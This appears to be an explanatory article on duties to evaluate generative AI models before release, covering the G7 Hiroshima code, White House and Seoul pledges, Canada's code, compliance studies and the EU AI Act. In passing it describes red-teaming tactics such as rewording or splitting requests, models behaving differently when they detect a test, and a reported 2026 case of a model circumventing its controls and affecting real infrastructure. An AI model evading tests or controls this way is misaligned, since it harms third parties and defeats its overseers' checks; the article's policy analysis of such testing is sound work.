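# Duties to evaluate generative AI risks before release, under voluntary codes and under law

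## What a pre-release evaluation duty is

A pre-release evaluation duty obliges the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out what harm the model could do before letting people outside the company use it. Governments began to set such duties in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Some are promises that companies made at a government's request, some are statutes with fines, and several fall between the two.

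A practical reason to test a model before release is that release can be hard to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output), anyone can copy the file and nobody can recall it. A model that runs only on the developer's own servers is easier to withdraw, but many people may have used it by then. Test results have also led companies to add safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes how several developers did so for new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

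### From training to release

Generative AI learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new text, images or sound. The duties mostly concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and especially frontier models, the most capable of their time.

A developer first collects and cleans training data, much of it from the internet. The model acquires broad knowledge from that data in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and feedback that rewards desirable outputs, usually alternating between training and testing until the model meets its specifications. The developer then builds the model into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web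 access.

Developers often release a model in steps. Their staff may use it for weeks before a few outside customers get access, and then everyone does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such a path in the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities, so the company held a 24-hour review before wide use by its own staff, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work, a restriction that its own safety policy did not require.

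### Evaluation, red-teaming, safeguards and risk assessment

Suppose a model can explain how to break into a company's computer network, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests.

A model evaluation tests whether the model is able to give the explanation. Testers can't tell if the model refuses, so they need a version without the refusal training. Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful only" version like this. Refusal training is a safeguard, as are filters that block dangerous outputs, monitors that flag suspicious accounts, and rules that admit only vetted users. In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat the safeguards, perhaps by rewording the request or splitting it into steps that look harmless individually. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that capability evaluations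 show whether safeguards are necessary and red-teaming shows whether they are sufficient.

A duty to evaluate is narrower than a duty to assess risk. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so assessing it requires the developer to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, what they could damage, and how much the model adds to what a search engine or an older model already offers. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a decision that can't be made from test scores alone. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions about this before release. A developer could therefore fully meet a duty to evaluate while releasing a model that most outsiders would think too dangerous.

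A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access, and its results depend on who is in it, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they run. A determined criminal may put in far more effort. Shah and colleagues try to compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They distinguish between releasing a model because it lacks the dangerous capability and releasing it because it has the capability but its safeguards withstand attack. The developer of the hacking model can make only the second argument, which is harder to make because red-teaming can measure how difficult a safeguard is to defeat, but there is not yet a way to translate that difficulty into a level of overall risk. Models also increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, which weakens both arguments.

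### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

The hacking example is a case of misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with the model's help. An accident involves no bad intent. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line by overloading it, because it lacked the information that the line needed maintenance. They call a system misaligned only if it "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intentions, but they use "know" so broadly that even a bias absorbed in training can count.

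Two events during testing in 2026 show the difference. In one, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an OpenAI model circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure. In the other, Anthropic had misconfigured its test environments, which let its models reach external systems. The first looks like misalignment and the second like an accident, though an outside observer would have seen much the same thing in both cases, a model under test interfering with somebody else's computers.

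The distinction matters in law because legislators list different risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the two longest-running regimes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes cyber offence in general, while SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, covers cyberattacks that an AI system conducts autonomously. A model that only tells a criminal how to break into a computer system fits the European list better than the Californian one.

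### Four questions about any duty

To describe an obligation, it is enough to state who owes it, what triggers it, what the developer must do, and what happens if the developer fails to do it.

According to METR's summary of SB 53, the law's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. One of these duties is to publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. Failure to publish can cost them up to $1 million per violation.

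The event that triggers the duty deserves more attention than it usually gets. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. California, by contrast, also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Such wording can affect which duties apply, and when, to a model like Mythos Preview, which staff had in February and a few partners had in April.

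*The Concept of Legalization*, a political science paper by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, has a related scheme that divides legalization into obligation (whether the rule binds), precision (how exactly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can have much of one and little of another. The EU regime is an example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act's binding duties for frontier developers as broadly worded, with the detail in a code that companies may decline to sign.

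### From guidance to prior approval

Guidance is the least binding on developers. A government or standards body describes good practice, but no particular company is obliged to follow it, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) is an example. Guidance can still be strictly worded. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 94 requirements phrased with "must", most of them outside binding law.

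A pledge names the company that owes the duty. Sixteen developers, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025); CSIS counts 20 signatories. A company that breaks its pledge risks criticism, but it can also rewrite the pledge. For that reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates voluntary commitments as the weakest of the institutional designs it examines.

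A legislature can also enact a duty without attaching a penalty, as Japan did in its 2025 law to promote AI. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were somewhat similar at first. They applied from 2 August 2025, but the European AI Office, which supervises compliance, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Statutes with penalties, such as SB 53, let an authority punish a developer that fails to test or report. The developer still decides when to release.

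Under a prior approval rule, a developer cannot release a model until an official agrees, as with a new medicine. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but neither the EU nor any US state requires prior approval. Developers that sign the EU code must submit a report on a model before they release it, but they don't have to wait for a reply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that SB 53 likewise covers reporting and gives nobody authority over deployment. Illinois comes slightly closer to prior approval. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day, though no official has to judge the model safe.

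### Why "voluntary" and "binding" are ends of a scale

The line between voluntary and binding rules blurs because a law can attach consequences to a text that nobody has to follow. One way is incorporation by reference, in which a statute or regulation cites an outside standard, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) explains. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* traces how US states have used documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST. In Texas, a developer that complies with the framework gains an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the facts alleged are true. California requires frontier developers only to disclose whether and how far they follow outside standards. Colorado's original AI law went furthest by requiring companies that deploy AI to adopt a framework of this kind, though a working group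 later proposed deleting the reference. The EU code is also voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

A company's own safety promises can become legally binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

Courts can impose a duty to evaluate before release without any AI statute. Negligence cases turn on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and Fryc shows that US judges accept industry standards, even purely advisory ones, as evidence of what reasonable care required. A developer that skipped a test recommended in a well-known code would find it harder to defend its conduct, especially if it had publicly promised to run the test. Following industry standards does not fully protect a developer either, since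 juries have awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that followed them but knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn of it. Most of the precedents concern products such as cars and tyres, so their application to AI testing is still a prediction, though a reasonable one.

A legal duty can also become closer to a voluntary one in practice if the authority behind it cannot check what developers do. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively strong on institutions but weaker on technical evaluation and on verifying compliance.

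A scale from voluntary to binding describes a single developer's duties better than a division into two groups does, because one company can owe duties of several kinds at once, and a pledge made in Seoul can end up in a framework that California enforces. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* concludes that governments do divide into two groups, those that legislate and those that only publish non-binding documents. That may well be right for countries, since half of the twenty jurisdictions it covers have no binding AI instrument of their own.

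The table lists the main instruments. Most of the dates come from CSIS, METR and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

| Date | Instrument | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Pledge |
| July 2023 | China's interim measures for generative AI services | Binding regulation |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order, in force until January 2025 |
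| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Voluntary code |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Declaration by governments |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Pledge |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Statute with penalties; model duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Bill that ended in a veto |
| December 2024 | Safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies | Pledge |
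| February 2025 | G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary reporting |
| May 2025 | Japan's law to promote AI | Statute without penalties |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Statute with penalties, in force from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Statute with penalties, in force from January 2027 |
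| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute, in force from this date |
| June 2026 | US framework for government access before release | Voluntary framework under an executive order |
| June 2026 | US export control directive on two Anthropic models | Binding order |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Statute with penalties, in force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

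## Voluntary codes and company pledges

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began while chairing the group that year. The code lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced AI systems, and the first and third deal most directly with testing before release. The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments work on more lasting rules.

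Companies have also made promises to individual governments, starting with the White House in July 2023. These pledges resemble the code in content, but each lists its signatories, so researchers have been able to check which companies kept their promises.

### The testing that the Hiroshima code recommends

Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks at every stage of a system's life. They should combine internal tests with independent external ones, and red-teaming is the only method the G7 names. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. Developers should also document their tests, keep their technical documentation up to date, and try to make the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system traceable.

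Testing at several checkpoints makes sense because a model changes during training. A test halfway through leaves time to fix problems, but later training can add new abilities, so the developer has to test again near the end.

The G7 lists seven risks for testers to consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for groups other than states
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
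- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical equipment and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to society, individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

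Testers can check for some of these risks fairly directly, for example by asking a model to find a flaw in software. Threats to democratic values are much harder to test before release, because they depend on who uses the model and how many people see the results. The last entry describes the size of a harm rather than its cause, so an attack on a power grid could fall under the second, third and seventh entries at once. The code sets no scores or thresholds for any of the risks, and two developers could test for the same one in entirely different ways.

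Under action 3, developers should publish a report for every significant new release, with details of their evaluations, the system's important limitations and its effects on society. The report should include the results of the red-teaming they used to decide whether the system was fit to leave development. The G7 set no deadline for the report, so a developer could publish it weeks after release. Under action 4, developers should also share information such as evaluation reports with other organisations and public authorities, again "as appropriate".

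### "Should", "as appropriate" and "commit"

Nearly every instruction to developers uses "should", which in international documents normally marks a recommendation. In the one sentence that uses the stricter "must", states "must" abide by their obligations under human rights law, while private companies' activities "should" be in line with international frameworks.

The G7 code uses the apparently stronger word "commit" to introduce its list of seven risks. Organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", which does not require any particular test. A company could meet this commitment on nuclear weapons by briefly discussing them and deciding that they were irrelevant to its music generator. "As appropriate" is sensible in such a case, since the G7 wrote the code for universities and public bodies as well as for the largest AI companies. But the developer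 alone decides what is appropriate, even when it is about to release a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network. After the list, organisations also commit to work with others to assess and adopt measures that reduce these risks. This goes further than paying attention, but the G7 did not specify which measures would be enough.

In the scheme of Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, the code therefore ranks low on obligation and moderate on precision, at least about when and how to test. It involves no delegation, because no third party has authority to interpret it.

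The strictest passage in the G7 text comes before the eleven actions. It says organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that help terrorists, "promote criminal misuse", weaken democratic values or create "substantial risks" to people's safety, security or rights, and calls such ways "not acceptable". Because the passage covers development as well as release, it could in principle apply to a model that is never released.

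However, the G7 did not connect this passage to test results. If a red team finds that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent, action 1 calls for "appropriate mitigation", but the code does not call for delaying the release until the mitigation works. A developer could also argue that only risks remaining after its safeguards count as "substantial", and the developer itself would estimate those risks.

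### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 governments promised in the code to develop tools for monitoring it. They gave the job to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects data and drafts policy standards. Organisations fill in a standard form about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers, as its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. The form went live on 7 February 2025, and the first round brought 25 reports.

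The OECD's public list had grown to 60 reports by 19 November 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both 2025 and 2026, and Google apparently did too. Amazon reported in 2025 and Cohere, a Canadian developer, in 2026. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers do not appear on the list. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had not reported by that date, although it was among more than 50 organisations that pledged to use a revised form, which the OECD (2026) launched in May.

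The number of reports is a poor measure of how many developers test their models, because organisations that only use AI can also take part. Participants include a preparatory school in Korea and the Paris transport operator RATP. The revised form does have separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that use the results.

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD (2025) concluded from the first reports by 20 organisations that many were developing increasingly sophisticated testing methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI tools that help examine a model's behaviour. All 20 had volunteered and reported on themselves. The OECD does not review or verify these reports, and it warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code.

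The OECD reports also describe an organisation's general practices. The OECD invites updates once a year, but a large developer may release several models in that time. To find out whether outsiders tested a particular model before its release, a reader has to look for the developer's own report on that model. The OECD reports are reasonable evidence that large developers now regard red-teaming as normal, but weak evidence of how thoroughly any of them does it.

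### What companies promised the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models "within scope", with help from independent experts. The risks it lists are weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying, and societal harms such as bias. The G7 appears to have reused this list in October 2023, in places almost word for word. The companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

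The phrase "within scope" excludes many models. The July text covers only models that are more powerful overall than any already released, and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models they must exceed. The pledge would not have required a company to red-team a model exactly as powerful as GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. This covers more companies, but it still leaves out a cheaper or smaller model released after a company's flagship, even if far more people use it.

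The introduction mentions a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", but none of the eight commitments includes a promise to hold a model back. If a red team found that a model in scope could help someone make a weapon, the pledge would commit the company to publishing a report, which could leave out details that would be dangerous to publish. A company may delay a release without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners.

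The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Biden administration called them a first step towards binding obligations. Biden's executive order on AI ended in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

### Canada's code

Canada's industry minister launched the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* for advanced generative AI on 27 September 2023 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). The code divides its measures between developers and "managers", the firms that put a system into operation, and adds further measures for systems open to the public. Under the code, both groups should assess reasonably foreseeable harm, including harm from malicious use. Developers should also use a wide variety of tests before deployment and carry out red-teaming.

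The code also says developers of public systems should conduct "third-party audits prior to release", but it does not define an audit or require the result to be published. Asking for an audit is still more demanding than anything in the Hiroshima code, because an auditor normally examines how a company did its work as well as how the model behaves.

Signatories accept the goal that "mitigations needed to ensure safe operation are put in place prior to deployment". Taken literally, this means a company should delay release until its safeguards are ready. The code contains no instruction for a risk that no safeguard can reduce.

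The government meant the code to fill a gap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* reports that the bill died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election. The code remained in place, and six organisations joined its 40 existing signatories in March 2025, according to the National Law Review. Signatories by November 2023 included Cohere and the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business association that apparently has no model to audit.

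### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

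This is the only one of the four texts that contains an explicit promise to stop. Signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below a set level. The company first writes down a threshold at which severe risk would be intolerable. It then tests how close the model is to that threshold, applies safeguards, and estimates whether the remaining risk is still too high.

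The company makes every decision. It should take advice from its home government on the thresholds, but only "as appropriate". A company that never wanted to stop could set its thresholds very high, or choose tests unlikely to show that a model had reached them. Companies may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. Still, published thresholds give outsiders something definite to hold a company to, which the White House commitments do not.

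The Seoul text is weaker on external testing. Risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", although the signatories separately affirm that they will follow current best practice, including external red-teaming.

| Text | Testing before release | Testers from outside the company | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Red-teaming for major releases of models in scope | External red-teaming with independent experts | No clause |
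| Canada, September 2023 | Assessment of foreseeable harm, varied tests, red-teaming | Third-party audits before release of public systems | Safeguards in place before deployment |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Tests at several checkpoints, in particular before release | Independent external testing | Some ways of developing or deploying AI "not acceptable", with no link to test results |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Risk assessment before deployment | External evaluations "as appropriate" | No development or deployment if risks stay above the company's own thresholds |

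### Pledges made in 2026

The next summit pledge had little to do with dangerous capabilities. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), these cover research on how people use AI in practice, to inform policies on matters such as jobs, and evaluations in more languages and contexts. A company could keep both commitments without testing whether its model helps to build weapons, though evaluations in more languages could help with safety, for example by showing that a model refuses a request in English but accepts it in Hindi.

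The White House took up AI safety again on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that the four-point plan centres on independent audits and internal controls, and sees it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

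Outside auditors could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, a check that the 2023 commitments lacked. Their effectiveness would depend largely on whether they could see unreleased models and publish what they find.

Two other efforts are even less settled. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland and promote "a human-centred approach" to AI. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the US Financial Industry Regulatory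 Authority, which, though private, can fine and expel brokers. An AI body with similar powers would be much stronger than any pledge so far.

### Whether companies kept their White House promises

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues studied the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

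The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The average for red-teaming was lower, at 35%. Wang and colleagues found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies and external red-teaming at eight, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered all the listed risks. Every company published what its models could do, but only five published safety evaluations.

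Even the 53% average is somewhat inflated. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but many received the points automatically because they made no models that generate either. Without the four questions on that commitment, the overall average would be about 47%.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI all received a point for external red-teaming and none for internal, but it seems unlikely that a company would bring in outside testers and do no testing itself. Some of the zeros probably mean only that a company published nothing on the subject. Wang and colleagues accept this, and point out that the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. But the White House text also has companies commit to disclosing their red-teaming procedures, so a company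 that published nothing about them could be in breach for that reason alone.

The scope clause helps the companies more, because a September signatory owed no red-teaming unless it had released a model stronger than its previous best. The study scored each company's flagship model, which may not have met that condition. The 35% is best read as the share of promised red-teaming practices for which companies gave public evidence, and actual compliance could be much higher.

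The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the table.

The study doesn't show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already suited the commitments. If so, the high scorers might have done much the same testing without a pledge.

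### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the publication of a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. This standard is strict, since a company that published a good framework with one element missing would fail along with one that published nothing.

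More companies have published safety frameworks since Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with a framework, compared with the twenty that had promised one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counts at least twelve, more than half of which announced theirs in 2025, the year of the deadline. This timing is some evidence that the pledge had an effect, although new laws in Europe and California also gave companies a reason to write such documents.

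*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the contents of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54%, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores.

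Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Signatories never promised to meet that standard, so these percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul text. The percentages also reflect what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what those companies do.

Some of their findings bear directly on the Seoul promises. Signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Yet all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Under the Seoul text, companies commit not to deploy a model that is too dangerous, but most frameworks use more guarded phrases, such as "may consider", for major steps like pausing development. Several companies also measured risk relative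 to their competitors, so one company could use another's dangerous release as a reason to go ahead with its own.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Signatories could revise their approach but had promised to explain why. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that another outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

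### A three-day test

Suppose a developer publicly endorses the Hiroshima code, has its own employees test a new chatbot for three days, and then releases it.

The clearest breach is the lack of outside testers. Action 1 "includes employing diverse internal and independent external testing measures", and that sentence is not qualified by "as appropriate". The developer might reply that all eleven actions apply only "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". That would be a fair answer for a small translation model but a poor one for a frontier model that can write working cyberattacks.

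If the three days were the only testing, the developer also ignored the recommendation to test at several checkpoints. The length of the test is easier to defend, because the code sets no minimum. It would be hard to show that the developer failed to give each of the seven risks "attention", since staff working around the clock could spend about ten hours on each.

If the developer publishes an accurate account of the three days, it follows action 3 but also gives its critics evidence that it disregarded action 1. A vague report would depart from both actions, though this would be much harder for outsiders to prove.

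The code imposes no consequences in either case, because it has no complaints body, fines, procedure for cancelling an endorsement or power to recall the chatbot. The developer could describe the three-day test in its next report to the OECD, which would publish the description without checking it.

The other pledges would lead to much the same result. The same test would not satisfy the Canadian code's call for a third-party audit or, if the model was powerful enough, the White House commitment to external red-teaming. Whether it satisfied the Seoul text would depend largely on the developer's own framework. None of the three carries a penalty. The developer would face one only if it were subject to a law such as California's SB 53, or if someone who had relied on its promise sued.

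## The duty to evaluate in the EU AI Act

A developer that breaks one of the pledges above risks little beyond bad publicity. If it breaks the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office.

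Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep records and share some of them. Only developers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", have to evaluate their models for large-scale harm. The Act separately bans some systems, including, since December 2026, those that generate child sexual abuse material.

### Records for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality". Because that term is vague, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* offer a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

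Article 53 gives the developer of such a model four tasks:

- write technical documentation on the model's training and testing, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Article 53 does not require developers to run any particular evaluation. A developer that tested a small chatbot for three days could simply write that down. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't need the first two documents (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), unless the model poses systemic risk.

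### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A systemic risk must come from the "high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The definition would cover a model that lets thousands of people break into hospital networks, but not one fraudster using a chatbot to write better letters.

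Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training compute for a language model is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are mostly the model's weights and tokens are fragments of words. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens. The total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the EU covers some models that SB 53 leaves out.

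The Commission can also add a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, autonomy and number of users. This power is useful because a newer model can match an older one with much less compute.

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capability condition, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they will often know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. The Commission should therefore hear of most such models long before release.

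A developer can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. If the Commission added a model by decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and can change the threshold as technology develops.

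### What Article 55 requires

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist, and most of the practical detail is in the EU's Code of Practice. As part of the evaluation, the developer must conduct and document adversarial testing aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks. Testing only whether a chatbot stays polite when provoked would not meet this requirement.

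Article 55 does not require external testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. The Act is weaker on external testing than the Hiroshima code or the White House commitments.

The developer also has a broader duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. But the Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, and no clause automatically blocks a release after a bad test result. A developer whose model gives real help with a nerve agent would still break the law by releasing it without adequate safeguards. The developer first decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and if the Commission disagrees, it has to challenge that decision.

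The developer must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, for example against someone who wants to steal the weights and remove the safeguards.

### Before and after release

Article 55 sets no date for the evaluation. The only step that Articles 53 to 55 expressly require "prior to" putting a model on the market is administrative. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

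The timing comes from recital 114, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints beside the article. It calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" the model's first placing on the market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. Still, a developer that has evaluated nothing by the day of release would probably already be in breach, because its duties apply from that day at the latest.

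| Duty | By the day of release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of learning that the model meets or will meet the capability condition | No fixed schedule |
| Technical documentation | Complete, with test results | Keep up to date |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | First evaluation done and documented | Evaluate again as the model or its risks change |
| Systemic risk | Assessed, with safeguards in place | Assess and mitigate continuously |
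| Serious incidents | A way to track them | Report without undue delay |
| Cybersecurity | Protection for the model and its infrastructure | Maintain it |

For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Models that only staff use

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 applies while only a developer's own staff use a model, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, after models under test at several companies got into other organisations' computers.

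The argument against applying it is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and prototyping. Article 2(8) also excludes such work from the Act's scope (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). If an unreleased model is not a general-purpose model, it can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment when something enters the market.

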